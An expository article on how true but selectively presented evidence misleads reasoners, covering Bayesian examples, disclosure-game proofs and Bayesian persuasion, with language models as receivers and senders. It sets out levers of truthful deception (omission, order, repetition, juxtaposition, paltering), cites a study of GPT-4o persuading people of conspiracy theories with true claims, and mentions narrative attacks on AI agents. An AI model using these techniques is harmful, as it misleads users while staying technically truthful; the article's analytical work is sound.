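# Selective presentation of true evidence to mislead AI reasoners

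## How true statements can support a false conclusion

Selective presentation means showing someone only true evidence, chosen or arranged to favour one conclusion. A sender holds the evidence and decides what to show, and a receiver has to reach a conclusion from that alone. Lawyers, advertisers and lobbyists have long done this to people. The receiver can now also be a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its answers depend partly on its training and partly on the text it is given at the time. Much of that text comes from parties with a stake in the answer, such as the owners of web pages that a search returns, or two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question.

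### The clever arguer

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a standard illustration. The owner of a sealed box that may or may not hold a diamond pays a "clever arguer" to sell it. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false but allows omissions. The arguer points to the box's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, and then to more signs, all genuine. If each sign ought to raise the buyer's confidence, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could persuade the buyer of anything, so the buyer's reasoning must be flawed.

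The mistake is easier to see with numbers. The buyer's prior is the probability they give to the diamond before the arguer speaks, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer gets the posterior by converting the prior to odds, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

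Suppose there are ten possible signs, each present with probability 0.6 if the box holds a diamond and 0.4 if it does not, independently of the others. The prior is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The arguer truthfully names four signs that are present. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the four together have a ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. A buyer who multiplies the prior odds by this ratio gets odds of about 5.06 to 1, a posterior of about 0.84. This is naive updating, because the buyer treats the four signs as if they had been revealed by chance.

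The arguer chose these four signs by following some selection rule, a procedure for deciding which true evidence to show. Suppose the rule is to name every sign the box has. Then silence about the other six means that they are absent, and each absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5⁴ × 1.5⁻⁶ = 1.5⁻², or about 0.44, so the posterior is about 0.31, below the prior.

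Or suppose the arguer has time to name only four signs, and names four at random from those present whenever the box has at least four. A buyer who hears four signs then learns only that the box has at least four. The probability of that is 0.945 for a box with a diamond and 0.618 for an empty one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.53 and the posterior probability of a diamond is about 0.60.

So the same four true statements support a probability of 0.84, 0.31 or 0.60 that the box is not empty, depending on why the buyer was told them. Since 62% of empty boxes have at least four signs, an arguer who mentions only four can bring a naive buyer's estimate to 0.84 for most of the empty boxes he sells without saying anything false.

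Zack Davis gives a similar example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), using a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89 if the reporter would have announced those three flips however they landed, but 0.06 if the reporter mentions all the heads and none of the tails. A larger body of evidence gives a selective reporter more to choose from. Davis notes that even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, enough for someone to pass it off as a coin that favours tails.

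### Conditioning on the showing as well as the fact

The general rule is to condition on the event that this sender chose to show this evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(sender shows E | H) / P(sender shows E | not H).

Naive updating replaces the probability that the sender shows E with the probability of E itself. Selection-aware updating leaves the formula unchanged, where "shows E" means that the sender shows E and nothing else.

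The Monty Hall puzzle depends on the same distinction. A prize lies behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, opens door 2. A contestant who conditions only on door 2 being empty gives doors 1 and 3 a probability of one half each. But under the host's rule, the host had to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, and would have opened it only half the time if the prize is behind door 1. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and the contestant should switch. Yudkowsky changes the host's rule and gets different answers from the same open door. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

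Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that the naive shortcut of conditioning on the bare fact U gives the right answer exactly when the receiver was equally likely to hear U in every possible world where U is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The arguer who names every sign violates it, because he is certain to name these four and stop if the box has only these four, and never does so if it has seven. A buyer could meet the condition by choosing four signs in advance and making the arguer report whether each one is present. If all four are present, 0.84 is the correct posterior.

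Grünwald and Halpern also show that the condition rarely holds when the possible messages overlap. In the standard Monty Hall game, where the host may open either of two doors, no rule the host could follow for choosing a door makes the shortcut correct for both. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to the choice of sample space, and holds that conditioning works well enough if that space includes the mechanism that produced the message.

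That proviso is hard to meet in practice, as Grünwald and Halpern admit. Someone reading a company's report on its own product does not know what the company would have printed if the tests had gone differently, and may not be able to list what it could have printed. Davis similarly argues that a Bayesian who knows the reporting rule cannot be fooled by it, while one who is mistaken about the rule can be fooled badly. The buyer who trusts the arguer as a neutral inspector is mistaken about the rule, even though the buyer multiplies the probabilities correctly.

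A receiver who knows how evidence was selected may still fail to correct for it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Benjamin Enke (2020) paid people to estimate the average of six random numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others if needed to show at least three, and withheld the rest. Control questions checked that everyone understood this procedure. A participant might see 130, guess "above", and then see 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130, but the two missing ones must be below 100 and so average 70 in expectation, which makes the best estimate 110. Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or not at all. A one-line reminder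 of the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, and Enke concludes that for many people the missing evidence had not come to mind.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates a community in which scientists run honest experiments on two theories and share their results with one another. A propagandist collects the results that favour the worse theory and passes only those to policy makers, who also hear from some scientists directly. Under many settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the falsehood. The finding is limited to naive policy makers, because those in the model take each result at face value. Policy makers who accounted for the selection would discount the results the propagandist sent.

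### Why a partisan's case still counts for something

The arguer's speech is still some evidence, even though he settled on his conclusion before he looked at the box. In the ten-sign example, the arguer who stops at four signs gave a likelihood ratio of 1.53, while a worthless speech would have given 1. He needs signs to make his case, and boxes without diamonds tend to have fewer of them. The harder his case would have been to make for a box without a diamond, the stronger it is as evidence. The table is for an arguer who always names a fixed number of signs if the box has that many.

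| Signs named | Posterior, naive updating | Posterior, selection-aware updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Almost any box has at least one sign, so naming one is very weak evidence that the box isn't empty. Only about 1% of empty boxes have eight signs, so a buyer who hears eight should be nearly as impressed as the naive buyer.

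Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because someone selected them. People who dislike an argument usually know their own side's best evidence already, so they learn nothing new when an opponent leaves it out, and the evidence the opponent does present still counts. Selective evidence is most dangerous to someone who is hearing a question argued for the first time, and from only one side. Courts address this by giving each side its own advocate, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are two possible answers, but much less well for questions with many sides.

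Under selection-aware updating, a true point in favour of a claim can be a reason to believe the claim less. The arguer in the earlier example names four signs whenever he can, so if he names only three, the other seven must be absent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5⁻⁴, and the posterior falls from 0.5 to about 0.16, although everything he said favoured the diamond. Taken further, treating silence as bad news leads to what game theorists call unravelling, in which senders end up disclosing everything.

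Weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested whether this drop comes from reasoning about the sender. In their "Stick Contest", a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant who gains if the judge says "longer" sees all five sticks and reveals one. If that contestant always shows the longest stick, a six-inch stick means none is longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

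The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as judge. Two-thirds expected the strongest available. After seeing the weakest favourable stick, this group's belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The rest, who expected something less than the strongest, stayed at 50.1. This is what one would expect if people draw inferences from what the contestant did not show. But Barnett and colleagues did not assign the expectations at random, and they concede that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention or motivation. Together with Enke's result, the study suggests that people can reason about selection when the sender's motive is obvious, but often do not when the filter is an impersonal rule on a screen.

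### Four levers of a truthful sender

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead by framing, emphasis or implication. A sender who never lies can still use the last two, which can be divided further into omission, order, repetition and juxtaposition.

In all the examples so far, the sender leaves out evidence that points the other way, and the receiver goes wrong by forgetting that such evidence might exist.

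The order of the evidence can mislead even when nothing is left out. Order makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, because the likelihood ratios of the ten signs multiply to the same product in any sequence. Real receivers may give extra weight to what they read first or last, or may interpret later items in light of earlier ones. If presenting the same evidence in a different order changes the conclusion, the change is called an order effect, and a sender who knows its direction can use it.

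Repetition misleads a reasoner who doesn't notice that several reports share one origin. A single sign raises the buyer's probability from 0.5 to 0.60. If the buyer hears about the blue stamp from the arguer, a brochure and a neighbour who read the brochure, and counts these three accurate reports of one fact as three independent signs, the probability rises to 0.77.

Juxtaposition places true statements side by side so that the receiver infers a false one. For example, an arguer might tell a buyer, "An insurance assessor visited the owner on Tuesday. On Wednesday the owner moved the box into a safe." The buyer concludes that the assessor found something valuable in the box, but the assessor may have come about a leaking roof, and the safe may have been the only dry place in the house. Checking each sentence would reveal no error, because the arguer never stated the false conclusion. Narrative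 attacks on AI agents, which string true items into a misleading story, rely on juxtaposition.

In research on people, "paltering" means actively using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes it from lying by omission, in which the deceiver merely fails to correct someone's mistaken belief. The paper's opening example is President Clinton's statement in January 1998 that there "is" no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months before.

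In one experiment on paltering, or misleading people with true statements, 98 pairs of people negotiated the sale of a property. The buyers knew that rezoning would soon allow commercial development and make the land far more valuable. Some buyers were told to answer honestly if the seller asked about their plans, and others to deflect with a true remark, such as that they had only ever done residential development. Of the sellers who faced deflecting buyers, 83% believed afterward that the buyer planned to build housing, against 38% of the others. In a second experiment with 156 pairs, the figures were 84% and 46%, and the buyers told to palter made 24% more profit. The comparison figures look high because only about half of the buyers told to be honest actually were. One of the five co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of research misconduct, which is a reason not to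 rely on the exact percentages.

A language model can also mislead people with true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue that the theory was true. Belief rose by about 12 points out of 100. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points. The effect was smaller partly because the model did not argue for the theory in some conversations. In those where it did, the effect was 64% as large as it had been without the truthfulness instruction. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the constrained model's claims as false, so the test did not completely isolate the effect of true claims. Costello and colleagues attribute the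 remaining effect mostly to selective emphasis, missing context and suggestive juxtaposition, and note that the truth of each claim in an argument may be weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

In that study the model was the sender. When models are receivers, the closest evidence on whether they take sources into account is discouraging. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models claims attributed to named sources and measured how far each claim moved their answers. Answers moved further for more popular sources, but not for more reliable ones. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources. Detecting false claims is little help against a sender who makes none. Reliable sources can also be selective, so a model that learned to weigh reliability would still have to account for what the source had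 left out.

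## Proofs about senders who can withhold evidence but not forge it

If a buyer treats silence as bad news, a seller who cannot lie may end up telling the buyer everything. Economists proved this around 1980 using disclosure games, in which a sender can withhold any of its evidence but cannot forge it. The result describes an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. It depends on several assumptions, and most later work examines how much the sender can hide when one of them is dropped.

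### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the label, print something vaguer, or leave the label blank. The seller never prints anything false, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to a warranty.

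Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the number they expect. If no seller used labels, every box would sell for the price of 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 would then gain by labelling the box with its true number. Once they do, the blank boxes hold between 0 and 50 apples and average 25, so sellers with 26 to 50 gain by labelling too. The average for blank boxes drops to 12.5, then 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and after seven rounds of this unravelling only the empty box has no label. Vague labels don't help the seller either. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" can conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven".

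Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them. Write θ for the product's quality, x for all the salesman's data and r(x) for his report. He can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium his report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least that high:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

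Both sides average to the buyer's original estimate of θ over all the data the salesman might have had. Since one side is never below the other, the two must be equal, so the report conveys everything that matters to the buyer.

Milgrom uses "extreme skepticism" to describe a buyer who assumes that whatever the salesman withheld is as unfavourable as the report allows. This assumption is correct only if the buyer knows that the salesman has the data, that disclosing it is free, and that he wants the estimate to be high. Milgrom adds that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

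### A sender who may know nothing

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the receiver knows the sender is informed. Some senders have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, so an informed sender with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

Take a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that the sender is uninformed. Informed senders disclose when quality is above some cutoff τ and otherwise stay silent. A sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so τ has to equal the average quality behind silence:

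τ = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × τ × τ/2] / [q + (1 − q) × τ].

The numerator combines the quality of uninformed senders, which averages ½, with that of informed senders below τ, which averages τ/2. The solution is τ = √q / (1 + √q), where q is the probability that the sender is uninformed. If the sender is informed with probability 0.5, informed senders with quality below about 0.41 stay silent. At 0.9 the cutoff is about 0.24. Even at 0.99 it is about 0.09, so a one per cent chance that the sender knows nothing is enough for the worst nine per cent of informed senders to stay silent.

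A selection-aware receiver is right on average in this game. When half of senders are informed, the receiver estimates a silent sender's quality at 0.41, which is the true average among silent senders. But the receiver cannot tell a sender who is hiding a quality of 0.05 from one who has nothing to report, so the estimate is too high for the sender hiding bad evidence and too low for the uninformed sender, whose expected quality is 0.5.

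### Costs, unclear motives and yes-or-no decisions

Disclosure may also have a cost, such as an audit fee or the loss of a trade secret. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed that senders with poor news then stay silent because disclosing it isn't worth the cost. If quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, the sender is informed, and disclosure costs c, a sender at the cutoff τ gets τ − c by disclosing and τ/2 by staying silent. These are equal when τ = 2c, so the bottom fifth of senders stay silent when the cost is 0.1.

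*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this and Dye's model as two cases of one theory, in which the sender privately knows the cost of disclosure. An uninformed sender is one whose cost is infinite. If half of senders are uninformed and disclosure costs the rest 0.1, the cutoff rises to about 0.52, compared with 0.41 for ignorance alone and 0.20 for cost alone.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common belief, senders can disclose everything even when disclosure is costly. If disastrous outcomes are frequent enough, silence looks so bad that even senders with poor news will pay to rule out something worse. But this depends on what the evidence is about. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, study senders who can pay to certify how recent their information is. Under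 their assumptions, the older information gets, the less its value changes with further age, with the change approaching zero. When information can be arbitrarily old, any positive cost therefore prevents full disclosure.

Unravelling also requires the receiver to know whether the sender wants a high or low estimate. Suppose a sender is equally likely to want either, and must reveal the exact quality or say nothing. If the receiver estimates 0.5 when the sender is silent, senders who want a high estimate hide every quality below 0.5, and those who want a low one hide every quality above it. The average hidden quality is then 0.5, which matches the receiver's estimate, so this is an equilibrium in which half of all the evidence stays hidden.

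A receiver can know exactly what the sender wants and still be unable to tell what silence means. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, describe a centrist politician who knows whether conditions favour the left or the right. A voter would gain 1 from electing the challenger who suits the conditions, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the centrist. The centrist would lose the election by revealing the truth, so prefers silence in both cases. The voter can get the centrist to reveal the truth only by treating silence as at least 90% likely to mean that conditions favour one particular side, and nothing justifies choosing that side over the other. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rejects equilibria that depend on such beliefs. In this example, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the centrist says nothing and wins.

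The early proofs let the buyer choose any quantity, so a slightly better estimate always earned the seller slightly more. Many decisions, however, are yes or no. For these, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that full disclosure need not happen in every equilibrium, because a seller with an excellent product loses nothing by being grouped with mediocre ones if the buyer still buys. Suppose a buyer will buy if expected quality is at least 0.6, and quality is uniform between 0 and 1. Every seller above 0.2 can say "at least 0.2". The average quality of those sellers is 0.6, so a buyer who reasons correctly will buy. The seller then makes a sale 80% of the time, compared with 40% under full disclosure. Titova and Zhang find that for yes-or-no decisions, if the range of qualities is fine enough, the seller can do as well this way as by committing in advance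 to an experiment, the arrangement known as Bayesian persuasion.

Finally, some or all receivers may be naive rather than sceptical, valuing silent senders at the prior average of 0.5. If all receivers are naive, every sender below 0.5 stays silent, and receivers overestimate those senders by 0.25 on average. If a share s of receivers are naive and the sender cares about the average estimate, senders below s/(1 + s) stay silent. With half the audience naive, the bottom third of senders stay silent, and the naive receivers value them at 0.5 when their true average is about 0.17. Sceptics partly protect naive receivers, because more senders would stay silent without them.

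### Showing a few items from many

Often a sender has far more evidence than anyone could read. Milgrom covers this case too, with a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the k most favourable. The buyer takes these at face value and assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is not deceived, but learns less than they would from the full data.

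It is less obvious whether the receiver would be better off choosing the items. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) reports that Fishman and Hagerty (1990) and Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) both found conditions under which the sender should choose. Fishman and Hagerty asked how much discretion to allow, and a small example shows why partial discretion can be best. A product has ten features, each equally likely to work or fail, and the buyer wants to know how many work. The seller may demonstrate one feature from a list the buyer draws up in advance, and will show a working one if the list has any.

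| Features on the list | Share of the buyer's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

If the list has two features, a successful demonstration is still decent evidence, and a failed one shows that both features fail. If it has ten, the seller can nearly always find one that works, so a success is very weak evidence. This assumes the buyer knows how long the list is.

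Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen study senders who show the highest of their readings. Whether this helps or harms a receiver who knows about it depends on how the errors in the readings are distributed. Suppose each reading is the truth plus an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten readings is too high by about 1.54 on average. A receiver who subtracts that amount is left with an error variance of 0.34, compared with 1 for a single random reading. If the errors are exponentially distributed, with most small but a few very large and positive, the highest of ten has an error variance of 1.55, so selection harms the receiver. The correction also depends on knowing the number of readings. A receiver who assumes there were ten normal readings when there were ten thousand will overestimate the truth by about 2.3 on average.

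Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, study a sender who wants the receiver to be well informed but would also like the receiver's action to be somewhat higher or lower than the receiver would choose. The sender has n truthful anecdotes, each equal to the true state plus random noise, and passes on one. In the equilibrium they analyse, the sender picks the anecdote closest to a target, and the receiver subtracts the average bias. If the target is r above the sender's own best estimate and the resulting average bias is δ, then

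r − δ = the difference between what the sender and the receiver want.

The anecdotes must therefore fall short of the target by that difference on average. A sender with plenty of anecdotes nearly always has one very close to any moderate target, so the shortfall can only arise far out in the tail, where anecdotes are scarce. So even a small conflict of interest leads such a sender to pass on an extreme anecdote, although a nearly perfect one was available. The receiver's action is still right on average but less precise.

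Having more evidence can make an expert less useful. Haghtalab and colleagues compare an expert who has many anecdotes but different preferences from the receiver with a friend who has few anecdotes but the same preferences. If the noise is normal, an expert with enough anecdotes is always the better source. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, the friend is better when the expert's preferences differ enough from the receiver's. For Laplace noise with a scale parameter of 1, the most extreme of a great many anecdotes has a variance of about 1.64, while the closer to the truth of two anecdotes, selected by a friend who knows the truth, has a variance of 0.5. The harm arises because the sender chooses after seeing the anecdotes. A sender who could commit to a selection rule beforehand would pick one that conveys as much information as possible, whatever its preferences.

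Gao considers large datasets from which the sender can delete records, when the receiver does not know how many there were originally. In one of her examples, a developer wants to prove that an algorithm predicts rain well. These are the proportions of each result for a good and a poor algorithm, along with the number of records a developer would need to show to pass off the poor one as good.

| Result | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | Poor algorithm, 150 records | Records shown |
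|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, was dry | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 20% | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| Predicted rain, was dry | 10% | 30% | 45 | 10 |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 10% | 10% | 15 | 10 |

The developer of the poor algorithm deletes 50 records, leaving exactly what the good one would generate in 100 trials. The deleted records include some correct predictions, so that the proportions look natural. The factor of 1.5 comes from the first row, where the ratio of good to poor is largest (60% to 40%). Gao proves that only these largest ratios affect the outcome.

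Selection here harms the receiver and honest senders who have little data. In Gao's version of the example, under one particular distribution of dataset sizes, a developer who shows less than a third of the maximum possible data gets a posterior of only 4/13 (about 0.31), down from a prior of 0.5, even if the algorithm is good and the developer has hidden nothing. Developers with poor algorithms and plenty of data gain. The outcome approaches full information as the receiver becomes certain of how much data the sender had. Gao also finds that recording results in finer categories never harms the receiver and often helps, since a detailed record can be harder to imitate.

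In Dye's model, senders disclose more when they are more likely to have evidence. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, find the reverse when people pass evidence down a chain. Each person adds one observation to whatever they received, then chooses what to pass on, hoping to make the next person optimistic. Sometimes the message gets lost and the chain starts again with nothing. Someone who receives a good signal has to allow for a run of bad ones around it that earlier people withheld. The more reliable the channel, the longer that run is likely to be, so passing on a mildly good signal can leave the next person less optimistic than withholding it would. As the chance of losing a message approaches zero, people pass on only the most favourable kind of signal.

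### Opposed senders and a single check

A receiver who isn't sceptical may still learn the truth if somebody else has a reason to reveal it. In the earlier diamond example, a naive buyer arrives at a probability of 0.84 from the seller's four signs. If a rival then names the six missing signs, the buyer revises this to 0.31, the correct probability given all ten facts, without having to think about anyone's motives.

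*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a receiver can reach the right decision using evidence from senders who can withhold it but not forge it. It concludes that a sophisticated, well-informed receiver may not need competition between senders. For a receiver who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that whenever the receiver is about to make the wrong decision, some sender who has the missing evidence prefers the right one.

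That condition is easy to break. If the seller and the rival each have time to show only four signs, their arguments cancel out and the buyer's estimate stays at 0.5, although the full evidence supports 0.31. Two drug companies competing for a patient have good reason to expose each other's failures, but neither will mention a side effect that both drugs share, even if the patient would be better off taking nothing.

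Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a receiver who hears the sender's case and can then check one fact before deciding yes or no. Suppose a product has two features, each scored independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants it only if the scores add up to at least 1. A buyer who always checks the first feature, and buys if it scores at least 0.5, makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the buyer instead lets the seller choose which feature to check, and demands a score of at least two-thirds, the error rate falls to a sixth.

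The buyer needs the higher standard because the seller will naturally point to the better feature. If that feature scores v, the other is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and v, so the total is more likely than not to reach 1 only if v is above two-thirds. A buyer who lets the seller choose but keeps the standard at 0.5 is again wrong a quarter of the time. The buyer doesn't need to commit to the two-thirds rule in advance, because they would also want to follow it after seeing the score. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this holds in general for their model, so the receiver gains nothing from being able to commit.

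### What the proofs ask of the receiver

A buyer who sees a blank label knows that the seller could have printed a number there, but a language model reading a web page may not know what an informed author could have included, and may be unable to tell from the evidence. In Gao's equilibrium, the dataset that a dishonest developer shows looks exactly like a complete one, so the reader needs independent information about how many trials the developer ran.

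The receiver must also know what the sender wants, which is difficult when a page lists no author or funder. The models in the experiments described earlier gave no extra weight to reliable sources, so they may not weigh a sender's motives correctly even when those motives are clear from the page.

Some receivers may also stop reasoning too soon. One that works out only the first round of the apple argument will value a blank box at 25 apples. Sellers with fewer than 25 will then leave their labels blank, and their boxes will hold 12 on average. A system could skip the rounds by always assuming the worst about missing information, but this rule fails when the proofs' other assumptions don't hold. In Dye's game with half of senders uninformed, it would value silence at 0 instead of the correct 0.41. If apple sellers never use labels, it would value every box at 0 apples, although the average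 box holds 50. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the receiver knows the sender's strategy, but a model reading an unfamiliar page has to guess whether the author left something out on purpose.

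## Bayesian persuasion in theory and in games played by language models

The senders in the disclosure proofs see their evidence first and then decide what to show. A sender can also act earlier, by deciding what evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who publicly chooses an investigation before anyone knows how it will turn out, and must then report the full result truthfully. The receiver knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly about the result, yet the sender can still get the decision they want far more often than under full information.

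### The prosecutor's investigation

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if an investigation always reveals the truth.

The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant, and incriminates an innocent one with probability x. By Bayes' rule,

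P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 when x is at most 3/7, so the prosecutor chooses 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60 and acquits the other 40. No investigation can produce more convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty, and only 30 defendants are.

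The judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but she convicts them because each is as likely to be guilty as not. The investigation doesn't help her, since she gets 70 verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. If she instead required a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of defendants convicted.

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment. If he could quietly drop results that cleared a defendant, the unravelling argument would apply.

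It also depends on the judge knowing the investigation's error rate. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who must infer the sender's rule from repeated dealings. A judge who estimated the error rate from past cases might put it slightly above 3/7 and acquit everyone. The prosecutor could guard against this by choosing a lower rate, such as 0.3. That raises the probability of guilt after an incriminating result to 0.59 but cuts convictions to 51%. Probine and colleagues show that the sender loses less from the receiver's uncertainty when there are fewer possible messages and when the receiver's best actions are more distinct.

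### Why average beliefs stay put

After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge gives 60 defendants a probability of guilt of 0.5 and the other 40 a probability of 0. The average is 0.3, which was her prior. This holds for any investigation and any correct Bayesian. If P(s) is the probability of result s, μₛ is the receiver's belief after seeing it, and μ₀ is the prior, then

Σ P(s) μₛ = μ₀.

This is because a receiver who expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every set of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some investigation. The sender therefore only has to choose the best way to spread the receiver's beliefs around the prior.

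There is a graphical method for solving it. Plot the sender's payoff v(μ) against the receiver's belief μ, and stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string traces the concave envelope of v, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. The best the sender can do is the height of the string at the prior:

V(μ₀) = max Σ P(s) v(μₛ), subject to Σ P(s) μₛ = μ₀.

The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. The string rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at a belief of 0 to a height of 1 at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

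If a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, the graph of payoff against belief is a straight line, and no investigation can raise the sender's expected payoff. A sender can therefore change what a correct Bayesian receiver does, but not what the receiver believes on average.

Naive receivers lack this protection. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's investigation for a perfectly accurate one would assign a probability of guilt of 1 to 60 defendants and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.6. Similarly, when the arguer names up to four signs, a naive diamond buyer's estimate averages 0.81 across all boxes, although only half of them hold diamonds. A selection-aware buyer's estimate averages 0.5. So if a receiver starts with accurate beliefs that then shift on average towards whatever senders argue for, the receiver is not correcting properly for selection.

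### Competing senders

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, ask whether a second sender helps. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation incriminated 60 defendants, 30 of them guilty, and a defence lawyer can order a further test on them. The lawyer picks a test that identifies two of the guilty with certainty and returns "doubtful" for everyone else. Of the 58 doubtful defendants, 28 are guilty, or 48%, so the judge acquits all 58 and convicts only two.

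The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears two innocent people in the doubtful group, leaving 28 guilty out of 56, and the judge would convict again. One side or the other can gain from a further test until the judge knows the truth about every defendant. Full disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium, with 30 convictions. Two prosecutors, by contrast, would have no reason to add tests to the investigation that convicts 60.

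This argument holds only if each sender can add to whatever the others reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that under this condition, competition never leaves the receiver with less information than the senders would have chosen together. Without it, competition can make the receiver worse informed. The condition fails in the earlier example of a seller and a rival who each have time to show only four signs, because neither can supply what the other left out.

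### Persuading by interpretation

A sender can also persuade without supplying evidence, by proposing an explanation of facts the receiver already knows. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a receiver who adopts a proposed explanation if it makes those facts at least as probable as her own explanation does.

Suppose the judge knows that the defendant left town on the night of the crime. She thinks guilty and innocent people each had a 0.5 probability of leaving, so her belief in guilt stays at 0.3. The prosecutor argues that a guilty person would certainly have left, but an innocent one would have left with probability only 2/7. This explanation gives the departure a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. It fits the evidence as well as the judge's own explanation, so she adopts it, and her belief in guilt rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

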